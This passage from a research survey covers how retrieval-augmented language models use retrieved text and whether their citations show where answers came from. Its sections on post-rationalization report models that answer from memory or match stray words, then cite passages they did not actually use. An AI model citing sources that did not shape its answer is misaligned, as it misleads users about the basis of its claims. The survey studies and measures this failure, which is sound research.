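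The result supports a preference for the text, but not the paper's claim that the final token relies solely on the text, because the answer kept most of its probability after the block. The answer may already have passed from the text to other tokens and from them to the final token, or it may have come from the weights.

### How Atlas decides whether to copy

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied Atlas, a model that its developers trained together with a retriever. They asked it for the capital of Sweden and varied the text:

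| What the text stated about Milan | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It became Sweden's official capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| It has been the capital since 1634 (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| It has been well known in Sweden since 1634 | Milan | 0.98 |
| It has been well known since 1634 (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| It became Italy's official capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |

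To find where such decisions happen, they measured

$$Y=\log\frac{P(\text{false answer}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{true answer}\mid\text{text})}$$

while copying internal values between runs. In one experiment, they took vectors from a run with a false name in the text and put them into a run with the true one. The vectors at the name itself had by far the largest effect on $Y$, which is what one would expect if the model copies the name.

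In another experiment, the researchers kept the false name in the text and added noise to the subject ("Sweden") or the relation ("capital"). Restoring those tokens mattered most in the early layers, and the answer name became important in later layers. The researchers conclude that Atlas first checks whether the text is relevant and then copies the name.

The Swedish examples suggest that this check can be crude. A text about Milan becoming well known in Sweden produced "Milan" with a probability of 0.98, even though it doesn't name a capital. A trace would correctly lead from that answer to the entry, but the entry doesn't support the answer.

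Most of the texts came from fixed templates, although the results were similar with passages that Atlas had retrieved. The researchers used only questions that the model could answer from its weights. They warn that an ordinary language model, trained without a retriever, may behave differently.

### Turning gradients into citations

MIRAGE, which Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses gradients to find the source of each word in an answer. First it looks for words that depend on the retrieved text. For each token $y_i$, it compares the model's output probabilities with and without the text, using a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

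$$m_i=\text{KL}\left(P^i_{\text{text}}\,\|\,P^i_{\text{no text}}\right)$$

A token whose score is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average counts as sensitive to the text. For each such token, MIRAGE finds the token $y_i'$ that the model would have produced without the text. It then measures how strongly each token $c_j$ of the text affects the gap between the two:

$$a_{ij}=\left\lVert\nabla_{c_j}\left(p(y_i)-p(y_i')\right)\right\rVert$$

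If the model writes "Kampala" but would have written "Entebbe" without the passages, the method looks for the words in the passages that changed the answer. It then cites the documents that contain the most influential words, for example the top 5%.

On questions in five languages, MIRAGE matched an average of 83.4% of human judgments about which documents support an answer, or 86.7% after calibration on 142 labelled examples. An 11-billion-weight model that checks whether one text implies another reached 84.2% with the help of machine translation. On long answers, MIRAGE's citations for the model Zephyr had an F1 score of 45.6, compared with 30.6 for the citations Zephyr wrote itself. For Llama 2 7B, the score rose only from 26.0 to 27.6.

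These scores measure support, while MIRAGE is meant to measure influence. In one case, a model wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, but the retrieved document said only that the code stops the siren. Zephyr and the checking model both cited that document, and MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues regard MIRAGE's result as correct because the document does not support the claim. But the model could still have made the claim by misreading the document, in which case a measure of influence should have detected the document's effect.

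MIRAGE also shares a weakness with removal tests. If the generator would answer "Kampala" with or without the passages, $m_i$ is close to zero and the method does not search for a source. The threshold also depends on the rest of the answer, so a word may count as sensitive only because the other words are even less so. The method needs two ordinary runs of the model and a gradient calculation for each sensitive token. This takes much less computation than removing passages one by one, but it requires access to the weights.

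### Stages and neurons

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Knowledge Utilization Mechanisms in LLM-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, followed the answer words of a passage through all the layers of several Llama and Qwen models. In each layer, they added up the attention between those words and three other parts of the prompt: the rest of the passage, the question, and the closing instruction to answer. The totals suggested four stages:

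1. In knowledge refinement, in the early layers, the answer words interact mostly with the rest of their passage.
2. In knowledge elicitation, information from the passage reaches the question.
3. In knowledge expression, from about a quarter of the way through, it reaches the place where the answer will begin.
4. In knowledge contestation, in roughly the last quarter, this flow weakens and the passage competes with what the model remembers.

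The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers put a false answer in the passage, so a reader can't use it to judge whether the passage is true. The pattern was flatter for irrelevant passages. Cutting the connection between the answer words and the question during elicitation made more difference for relevant passages than for others, which suggests that the model assesses relevance at this stage.

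The evidence for contestation is less direct. Attention to the answer words falls in the last layers, but a gradient-based measure suggests that more attention would help the model. Wang and colleagues infer from this that memory is competing. Attention might also fall because the answer has already reached the place where it is used. As with the attention weights in KBLaM, the amount of attention a word receives does not show its effect on the output.

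To separate the two sources more directly, the team looked for neurons tied to each. They measured how often each neuron was active when the model answered from memory and when it had a passage, then scaled the two rates to add up to one. The knowledge activation probability entropy (KAPE) is

$$\text{KAPE}=-\left(p_{\text{int}}\log p_{\text{int}}+p_{\text{ext}}\log p_{\text{ext}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{int}}$ is the share for memory (internal knowledge) and $p_{\text{ext}}$ the share for passages (external knowledge). A neuron that is equally active in both cases scores 0.69, the maximum with natural logarithms. One with shares of 0.98 and 0.02 scores 0.10. The researchers took the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, dropped those that were rarely active, and switched off the rest by setting their activations to zero. These are the average percentages of exactly correct answers for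 Llama 3 8B on three datasets:

| Neurons switched off | Passage with the answer | Noisy passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.96 | 16.75 |
| Internal | 49.39 | 13.31 |
| External | 43.32 | 18.05 |

Switching off the external neurons did the most damage when the passage was good and helped slightly when it was bad, as expected from the labels. But the internal neurons also mattered when the passage contained the answer. Either the model still drew on memory in those cases, or some of these neurons have a more general function. Switching off the same number of random neurons would help distinguish these explanations.

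Labels like these may also be unstable. Fouilhé and colleagues describe earlier research in which attention heads that seemed to promote either memory or context switched roles after a small change in the conflict.

### Attribution graphs of right and wrong answers

An attribution graph tries to show the whole route from the prompt to the answer. The method comes from *Circuit Tracing*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, adapted it to RAG. They built each graph in four steps:

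1. They replaced the model's feed-forward components with transcoders, networks that imitate those components using a small number of active features at a time. Features are easier to interpret than ordinary neurons.
2. They ran the prompt and froze the attention weights at the values from that run. With these fixed, the contributions of the features simply add up.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
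4. They combined the features at each token, which gave a graph of tokens joined by weighted arrows.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ as

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ the strength of the connection. If a feature for "Kampala" has an activation of 5 and its connection to the answer has a strength of 0.4, it contributes 2.

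Guo's team had Llama 3 8B answer questions that require facts from several passages. From each of three datasets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue), they took 500 right and 500 wrong answers, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and compared the graphs:

| Property of the graph | Right answers, compared with wrong ones |
|---|---|
| Longest path along the arrows | Longer |
| Average number of arrows per token | Higher |
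| Share of possible arrows that exist | Higher |
| Share of token triples with no arrows between them | Lower |
| Share of token triples in which two tokens feed a third | Higher |
| Importance of the single most central token | Lower |

Right answers also involved more activity in the middle layers (about 8 to 18 of 32), while wrong answers involved more in the early layers. The graphs of Qwen 3 8B differed in a similar way. Guo and colleagues interpret the pattern in right answers as deeper reasoning that draws on evidence from more places.

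Part of the difference may come from the length of the reasoning the model wrote out before each answer. The number of tokens affects both the longest path and the share of possible arrows that are present. If right answers tended to come with longer or shorter reasoning than wrong ones, the graphs would differ for that reason alone.

The paper also calls the wrong answers "unfaithful", but its labels record only whether an answer was correct. They count an answer as unfaithful even if it accurately repeats a misleading passage, and as faithful if it is correct but came from memory. The graphs therefore compare correct with incorrect answers, so it remains unclear whether answers faithful to the passages look different from hallucinated ones.

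To study the errors, the researchers used 667 MuSiQue questions with a mixture of helpful and distracting passages. When the model was wrong, less information passed among the question's own tokens in the first eight layers, and more went from the question to answer words that matched the retrieved text. Guo's team concludes that the model relied on text that resembled the question before it had processed the question's meaning. A strong trace from the store to the answer was more typical of mistakes in this experiment, so it is not in itself a reason to trust the answer.

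### Detecting and preventing errors

Guo and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from a graph whether the answer was right. For each dataset, they used 500 graphs for training and validation and 500 for testing. As a baseline, they asked Llama whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The graph detector improved accuracy by 11.53% on average. This baseline is easy to beat because models are often poor judges of their own answers. A detector that used only the length of the answer would be an informative comparison. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) builds its graphs directly from attention weights, so it doesn't need transcoders.

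The team then tried to prevent errors by changing attention while the model ran. In the lower layers, they multiplied attention among the question's tokens by 1.5 and attention to the retrieved text by 0.5. In the higher layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the generated answer by 1.5. Accuracy on the 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. One question asked which character a singer played in the film *Country Strong*. The unmodified model named only the singer, Tim McGraw, while the modified one also named the character, James Canter.

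This is better evidence than the comparison of graphs, because the researchers changed the flow of information and the answers improved. But they tested the remedy on the same 667 questions they had used to study the errors, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. They also made all three changes together, so the result does not show which of them helped.

### Why the model attended to one passage

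Freezing attention makes the graphs possible but hides part of the explanation. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku is given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The attribution graph shows an arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word rather than another. According to the paper, this omission "renders attribution graphs useless" for many prompts.

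The omission is serious for RAG. If the prompt contains one passage about modern Kampala and another about colonial Entebbe, the graph could show that "Kampala" came from the first, but not why the model used that passage instead of the other.

Kamath and colleagues fill some of the gap by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. They can do this because the query and key vectors are approximately sums of features, so the score is approximately a sum over pairs. In the example, some attention heads responded to a feature that marks the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed that feature from "Sally" in those heads, the model predicted other aunts' names. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when one stops attending. Such compensation would also make any experiment that blocks attention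 underestimate how much a passage matters.

Their method does not automatically show why a head ignored the other words, and parts of some circuits remained hidden. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) also look for the signals that make a head attend to a particular token, using a single run and no replacement model.

Someone still has to interpret the result. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates some of this work, but its tests covered only one model and a few tasks. Long prompts are also an obstacle. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge computer code, skipped prompts of more than 550 characters, while ten retrieved passages of 100 words each would come to about 6,000 characters.

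### A known input and a stored fact

Engineers use a store partly because nobody can read the network, but the model still uses that network to turn a retrieved entry into an answer. To explain fully why a model answered "Kampala" from a passage, we would need to understand many of the same mechanisms that produce an answer from memory.

The store still makes the task much easier, because we know where to start. If the prompt has ten passages, a person can read them all, whereas TrackStar had to search 365 million documents to trace an answer back to the training data. We also know where the word "Kampala" is in the prompt, so we can block attention to it or replace it with another name. A fact in the weights has no such position, so researchers have to search for the layers that matter, and Hochman and colleagues found that many facts have more than one route through those layers.

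Conflicts between two facts are harder to detect when both are in the weights. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied models that prefer an outdated fact even though they have also learned the newer one. Copying values in a single layer changed 72 to 85% of the answers, so researchers who already know about a conflict can intervene on it. But the paper's detector was close to chance at recognising such conflicts. In RAG, one of the two answers is in the prompt, so a person or program can compare it with the answer the model gives without documents.

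The advantage of retrieved text shrinks once the network combines it with knowledge in the weights. If a passage prompts the model to recall a fact, part of the trace leads back into the weights. Attribution graphs might help here because they measure contributions in the run that produced the answer. They could in principle identify a passage that the model used but did not need, which removal tests miss. To test this, researchers could train one model to always copy a well-known fact from its prompt and another to always recall it, then check whether the graphs tell them apart.

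## Whether a citation shows where the answer came from

Most people who use a RAG system can't remove passages and rerun the model, let alone trace its layers. They see an answer with a numbered citation after each sentence. In many systems the generator produces that number the same way it produces every other token, so the number may not show where the sentence came from.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines two properties of a citation. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the system retrieved the document and the document causally affected the statement.

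In their example, someone asks for the capital of Germany. Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital, and document 2 only mentions that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes the answer from document 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model recalls the answer from its weights and then cites document 1 because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" occurs there, the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful. The last two cases are post-rationalization, in which the model writes an answer without regard to the sources and then adds a citation that fits it. The first two cases produce the same text, so a reader can't tell them apart.

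Some systems write the whole answer and then look for sources. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) calls this post-generation attribution. Wallat and colleagues regard these citations as unfaithful by design, because the system didn't use the sources to write the answer. A system that retrieves documents first and cites them as it writes can produce faithful citations, but they are not guaranteed to be faithful.

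### How researchers check support

Most evaluations test only whether the cited text supports the statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual standard, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Under AIS, a statement $s$ is attributable to a cited text $P$ when an ordinary reader would agree that "According to $P$, $s$". For example, suppose a paragraph says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, was released in November 1968. A reader can agree that, according to this paragraph, he was 25 when the album came out, even though the paragraph never states his age.

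Annotators first have to work out what a sentence means in context, because a chatbot may write only "he was 25 years old". They may also need outside knowledge. For example, running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes support a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the annotator knows which three films belong to it. The standard doesn't cover the quality of the source, so the answer "Entebbe" with a citation to a colonial gazetteer would pass.

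Human judgments are expensive, and Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, replaced them with an entailment model, a network trained to judge whether one text implies another. Their benchmark, ALCE, has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Let $\phi(T,s)$ be 1 if the entailment model judges that text $T$ implies statement $s$, and 0 otherwise. If $C_s$ is the set of passages cited for $s$, joined together, then

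$$\text{recall}(s)=\phi(C_s,s)$$

A statement without a citation gets 0. Precision is a score for each individual citation. ALCE treats a citation $c$ as irrelevant if

$$\phi(c,s)=0\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(C_s\setminus\{c\},s)=1$$

that is, if $c$ can't support the statement alone and the other citations can support it without $c$. All other citations get 1, as long as the statement has full support.

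Suppose a sentence states that Kampala is Uganda's capital and lies near Lake Victoria, and cites one passage for each fact. Neither passage is enough alone, so removing either would leave part of the sentence unsupported, and ALCE counts both citations as precise. If the first passage had contained both facts, ALCE would have marked the second as irrelevant, even though it supports half the sentence. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a similar case and avoids the problem by splitting sentences into single claims.

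With five retrieved passages, the 2023 version of ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% on ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions that Mody also used. In another test, it answered without any passages, and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers were almost as accurate (38.3% compared with 40.4%), but citation recall fell to 26.7%. An entailment check can catch many citations added afterwards, because the search often finds no passage that supports the sentence. When the search does find one, the citation passes the check even though the model didn't use that passage to write the answer.

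Judging support more accurately wouldn't solve this problem. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes a proposal to replace entailment models with large language models, which may be more accurate but would still compare only the statement and the passage. *ProvenAI* (2026) reports influence separately from whether the answer is right and whether the titles of the cited documents match the expected ones. It measures influence by checking whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

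### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They reasoned that if adding irrelevant text to the prompt doesn't change the answer, it shouldn't change a faithful citation either.

The model first answered questions from Natural Questions, using five retrieved passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and ran the model again to see whether it cited that document for the phrase. It did so 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited the document for something else. These percentages exclude the roughly one-third of cases in which the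 phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. They measured how often the model cites the changed document with the planted words and how often it does so without them, then subtracted:

$$\text{effect}=P(\text{cites it}\mid\text{planted words})-P(\text{cites it}\mid\text{no planted words})$$

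Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen 2.5 7B, which had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. When asked who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the Wikipedia article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the", four words from the model's own sentence, to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

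The control rate must be zero for relevant passages that the model had not cited. Without the planted words, the prompt is identical to the original, and the model always generates the most probable token, so it repeats the original answer and citation.

The control made the most difference for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model had cited all of these documents before the change, so if a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the control rate was 100%. After the change, the model cited them in 79 to 90% of cases, so the effect was negative. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, the effect was 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points.

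Their main results are for the relevant but uncited passages. The table gives the percentage of cited statements whose citation moved to the planted words, for the base model and for three search agents trained from it:

| Dataset | Qwen 2.5 7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
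| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

RAGTruth uses web text and has longer answers than the other three datasets, which use Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences explains the lower rate.

The developers of the three agents used reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer and, for R-Search, steps in its search. The reward does not depend on whether a citation points to the passage the model used, and the training brought no detectable improvement. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed smaller gains. The only statistically significant change was for the worse, an increase of 3.0 points for R-Search on RAGTruth.

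These agents normally run their own searches, but here they had to answer from five preselected passages in an unfamiliar format. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model. The comparison therefore shows little about how the agents cite when they search for themselves.

### When planted words become a partial source

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation of the moved citations. The plot summary mentions the Joker, and after the change it also contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the". The prompt restricted the model to answering from the passages, so citing one that now contains part of the answer could count as following instructions. The planted words may also have influenced the answer, in which case the new citation would be partly faithful.

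When the researchers planted the same words in a passage from an unrelated question, the effect for the base model was 10.8 points on Natural Questions, 4.4 on QAMPARI, 7.6 on HAGRID and 2.1 on RAGTruth. These effects are smaller than the main effect, so some of the main effect probably depends on the rest of the passage being about the same subject. But the model still sometimes cited an unrelated passage with four stray words at the end instead of one that supported the whole statement.

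The objection also doesn't explain why the model abandoned the better source, but it does weaken the claim that one citation in seven is unfaithful. In the Joker example, the model may well have read the answer in the passage about Ledger the first time and cited it faithfully. The test shows that a few matching words can redirect a citation. It would miss cases where a model recalls an answer from memory, cites a supporting passage and keeps citing it after the matching words were planted.

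Changing the planted name to "Jack Nicholson" would test the moved citations further. If the model still answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the plot summary, the citation would be plainly wrong. Varying the position of the planted words would also help, since Khan and Bhuyan always put them at the end of a passage.

### What makes Llama add a citation

A model that cites by matching names would behave much like this. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal values of Llama 3.1 8B to see whether it cites this way. For example, they asked it for the capital of Uganda and gave it a single document, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In a second run, they replaced the document with a sentence of the same form about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

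After "Kampala", the model can either open a square bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. Let $g$ be the raw score of the bracket minus that of the full stop. The researchers copied internal values from one run into the other and calculated

$$\text{score}=\frac{g_{\text{patched}}-g_{\text{irrelevant}}}{g_{\text{relevant}}-g_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

Suppose $g$ is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component's values from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises $g$ from −2 to 1, the score is 3/6, which means the component restores half of the difference.

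The process they found begins with the name in the question:

1. In the first layer, a feed-forward component processes "Uganda" where it appears in the document.
2. This information reaches "Uganda" in the question and seems to mark it as a name that the document also contains. Copying the values at this one word could restore or break the citation, although the question itself was the same in both runs.
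3. Many attention heads and feed-forward components in layers 10 to 20 pass the signal on. Head 8 in layer 15 is especially important, because giving it the values from the irrelevant run removed more than 60% of the preference for citing.
4. Later components, including head 13 in layer 24, raise the score of the bracket relative to the full stop.

Copying any single component from the relevant run did not restore the citation. It typically recovered only 10 to 30% of the difference, so several conditions apparently have to hold before the model cites.

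The values at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among those that most affected whether the model cited a document, though signals from earlier layers do come together there. If the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it, those values should have mattered a great deal. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model may decide whether to cite by a shallow rule that runs alongside the process that produces the answer.

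They did not trace how the model produced the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than this suggests. The design also favoured name matching, because the irrelevant documents stated the same kind of fact about a different subject and so differed from the relevant ones mainly in the name. A document such as "Kampala is the largest city in Uganda" would be a harder test, since it contains both names but not the fact. The experiment tested one model, with one short document at a time.

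The researchers also scaled the outputs of the components they had found. Multiplying them by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations in selected cases and hardly affected the answers. Multiplying them by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. But on the whole PopQA set, larger multipliers made the model add more citations both where they belonged and where they did not, and 1.1 gave the best balance.

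On HotpotQA, where a correct citation had to list every necessary document and no others, multiplying the components by 1.2 raised the success rate from 0.1% to 2.4%. These interventions confirm that the components affect how often the model cites, but they don't make its citations depend on which documents it used.

### Replacing a date in every passage

*Cited but Unused*, a paper by Abbas, Zia and Windridge, tests where an answer came from by examining the answer instead of the citation. The researchers find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it with a false one throughout the passages and ask the question again. They label the answer as coming from the passages if it contains the false number, and from memory if it repeats the original. They discard answers that contain neither.

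For example, they changed the passages about the Seljuk Empire to give 1866 as the year it began. Qwen 2.5 7B still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages. When they changed the release year of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model answered 1967, even though that is absurd.

The main test used 800 questions from ASQA, with five passages each:

| Model | Answers from memory (%) | Memory answers with a citation (%) |
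|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1.2 | 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 6.5 | 44 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.3 | 95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.2 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 13.3 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 94 |

The four larger models cited their memory answers about as often as their other answers. The two smallest often gave no citations, and the 17% is one answer out of six.

Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more, though the evidence is mainly the gap between the two smallest models and the largest. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama's rate was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. The number of passages made no clear difference, but the rate for Qwen 7B rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four.

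The rates also depend on how far the false year is from the true one. In the main test, the two were usually 18 to 40 years apart, and the rate was 8.2% for Qwen 7B and 13.3% for Qwen 14B. The rates fell to 4.6% and 8.5% when the gap was 2 to 5 years, and rose to 16.3% and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an impossible date is behaving sensibly, and Abbas and colleagues accept that the test partly measures resistance to contradictory evidence. They consider the smallest gap the closest to a pure test of where the answer came from.

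Even then, the label describes the run with the false date. A model could take the true date from the original passage and fall back on memory only when the passage looks wrong, in which case the test would overstate its reliance on memory. The test could also understate that reliance. Qwen 7B could give 220 of the answers without any passages, but it switched to the false number in 191 of those cases, and some of those 191 answers may originally have come from memory.

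### A date left in the title, and a model that objected

The published rates are much lower than the ones the researchers first obtained, when their software replaced dates in the body of each passage but not in its title. For example, a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give 2029 in the text. The test counted an answer of 2016 as memory, even though the model could have read it in the title.

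The mistake was found when people labelled answers without seeing the automatic labels. They disagreed with the software in 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them because of titles. In the original data, the true number was still visible in a title or in the question for between 31% and 95% of the supposed memory answers. After the correction, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen 7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Other tests that swap names or dates could have the same flaw.

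Qwen 14B also objected to some of the false sources, a response the test had not allowed for. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the false year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be wrong. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, it reported the false number, gave the one from its weights and objected to the source. Qwen 7B did this once. Qwen 14B still raised 43 objections when the dates were changed by 2 to 5 years, so it was not objecting only to impossible dates.

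Abbas and colleagues count answers that report both numbers and name the conflict as coming from the passages, because these answers include the false number. Excluding them would raise the rate for Qwen 14B from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither the passages nor the model's weights fit well as the sole source of such an answer. Readers can learn more about its origins from the answer itself than from an ordinary citation.

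### Trying to detect answers from memory

A system can't replace dates and ask again for every question it receives, so the researchers looked for a quicker way to detect memory answers. They compared methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen memory answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen passage answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

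The table gives averages over the six models. The researchers wrote their own versions of the published methods.

| What the method measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change at the disputed token when the passages are removed (two versions) | 0.79 |
| Change over the whole sentence (ConSens) | 0.70 |
| Change in the sentence's likelihood | 0.67 |
| Likelihood with only the cited passage (sufficiency) | 0.67 |
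| Leave-one-out (two versions) | 0.61 |
| Likelihood without the cited passage (necessity) | 0.59 |
| Entailment | 0.51 |
| Margin between memory and passages (TrustMargin) | 0.46 |

The token method works because a model that learned "1037" in training already gives it a high probability without any passages, so adding them changes little. Scoring a whole sentence makes this effect harder to detect, because most of the words have nothing to do with the date. Removing only one passage also makes it harder to detect, since other passages may contain the same date. The researchers ran the published version of ContextCite on Qwen 7B, and it scored 0.51.

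Entailment checks did no better than chance, and three other entailment models gave similar results. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that agrees with it. In ordinary use, that would defeat any check of whether the passage supports the answer, but it can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the true number from every passage. On Qwen 7B, none of the passages cited for the 35 answers from memory contained the number in the answer. The entailment model still gave these answers a higher average score (0.329) than answers taken from the passages (0.214). It missed contradictions between dates, which a stronger checker might catch. The experiment is therefore evidence against these particular checkers, while the case against support checks in general rests on reasoning about post-rationalization.

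The token method measures whether the model could answer without the passages, not whether it answered from memory. Among answers that Qwen 7B could give without passages, 13.2% came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the others. When the researchers looked only at the first group, the method's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.65.

The test also specified which number the detector should examine. When the detector had to scan all the numbers in an answer from Qwen 7B, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

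Whether such a detector is worth using depends on the cost of its mistakes. If missing a memory answer is $c$ times as bad as flagging a sound one, flagging helps only when

$$\text{precision}>\frac{1}{1+c}$$

where precision is the share of flags that are right. With equal costs, more than half of the flags must be right. The best precision on any model was 45%, so 100 flags would catch 45 memory answers and wrongly question 55 sound ones. If a missed memory answer is three times as bad, 25% precision is enough, and flagging reduces the total cost by 32% for Qwen 14B. For the other five models the reduction is between 0 and 7.4%.

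### Why the rates differ

The planting test and the date test can give opposite results for the same answer. Suppose a model copies "Kampala" from one passage but cites whichever passage has the most matching words. Planted words would move its citation, yet its answer would change to "Jinja" if someone changed the passages. Another model might always recall the capital from its weights and cite the passage that best supports it. Planted words would not move that model's citation, but changing the passages would not change its answer either.

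| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan | *Cited but Unused* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the prompt | Add a cited phrase to another document | Add four words of the answer to another passage | Replace a number in all passages |
| Sign of failure | The citation follows the phrase | The citation follows the words | The answer keeps the old number |
| Model size (weights) | 104 billion | 7 billion | 0.5 to 14 billion |
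| Rate | 12 to 57% | 2.9 to 14.8% | 1.2 to 15.7% |

The similar ranges in the last two columns are therefore a coincidence. The two planting studies found rates of 57% and 14.0%, a gap that is harder to explain because both used Natural Questions and planted words in relevant but uncited passages.

Abbas and colleagues suggest that the 57% is high because the condition was designed to provoke the behaviour, but Khan and Bhuyan used the same condition and found 14.0%. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the old phrase reappeared, but that isn't enough to explain the difference either. In Khan and Bhuyan's control runs, the four words reappeared in 60 to 74% of answers. If the share was similar after planting, counting only those answers would raise the 14.0% to about 23% at most.

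The number of citations allowed may matter more. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it can cite the planted document as well as the original. In Khan and Bhuyan's test, each sentence could have only one citation. The phrases were also shorter in the first study. Finally, Command R+ writes its answer once without citations and then again with them, which may make it more likely to match words. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time.

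### Binding the text to its source

A system can choose its evidence before it writes, instead of checking citations afterwards. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) splits the task into three steps. A model selects short pieces of text from the documents, groups those that belong in the same sentence, and then writes one sentence from each group in turn. Each group becomes the citation for its sentence.

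The test used Google's Gemini on questions that need long answers. The baseline was a version of ALCE's method, in which the model cites sources as it writes. An entailment model scored whether the citations supported the answers.

| Method | Sentences with support (%) | Average length of cited text (tokens) | Sentences with no citation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and cite together | 49.8 | 2,153 | 26.9 |
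| Choose evidence first | 78.7 | 65 | 0 |
| Choose first, then plan and write in one step | 89.3 | 48 | 0 |

On summaries of several documents, choosing the evidence first lowered support from 88.7% to 79.5%, or to 72.8% with the combined step, but the citations were again much shorter. Shorter citations more than halved the effort of checking facts.

Slobodkin and colleagues argue that the chosen pieces serve as the citations because they guide the writing. This makes the pieces more likely to influence the answer but doesn't ensure that they do. The writing model can still draw on its weights, and it can also draw on the surrounding text, because the prompt marks the chosen pieces within the documents instead of showing them alone. A model that already has Uganda's capital in its weights might also select the sentence about Kampala because it matches that answer, in which case the post-rationalization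 would happen during selection.

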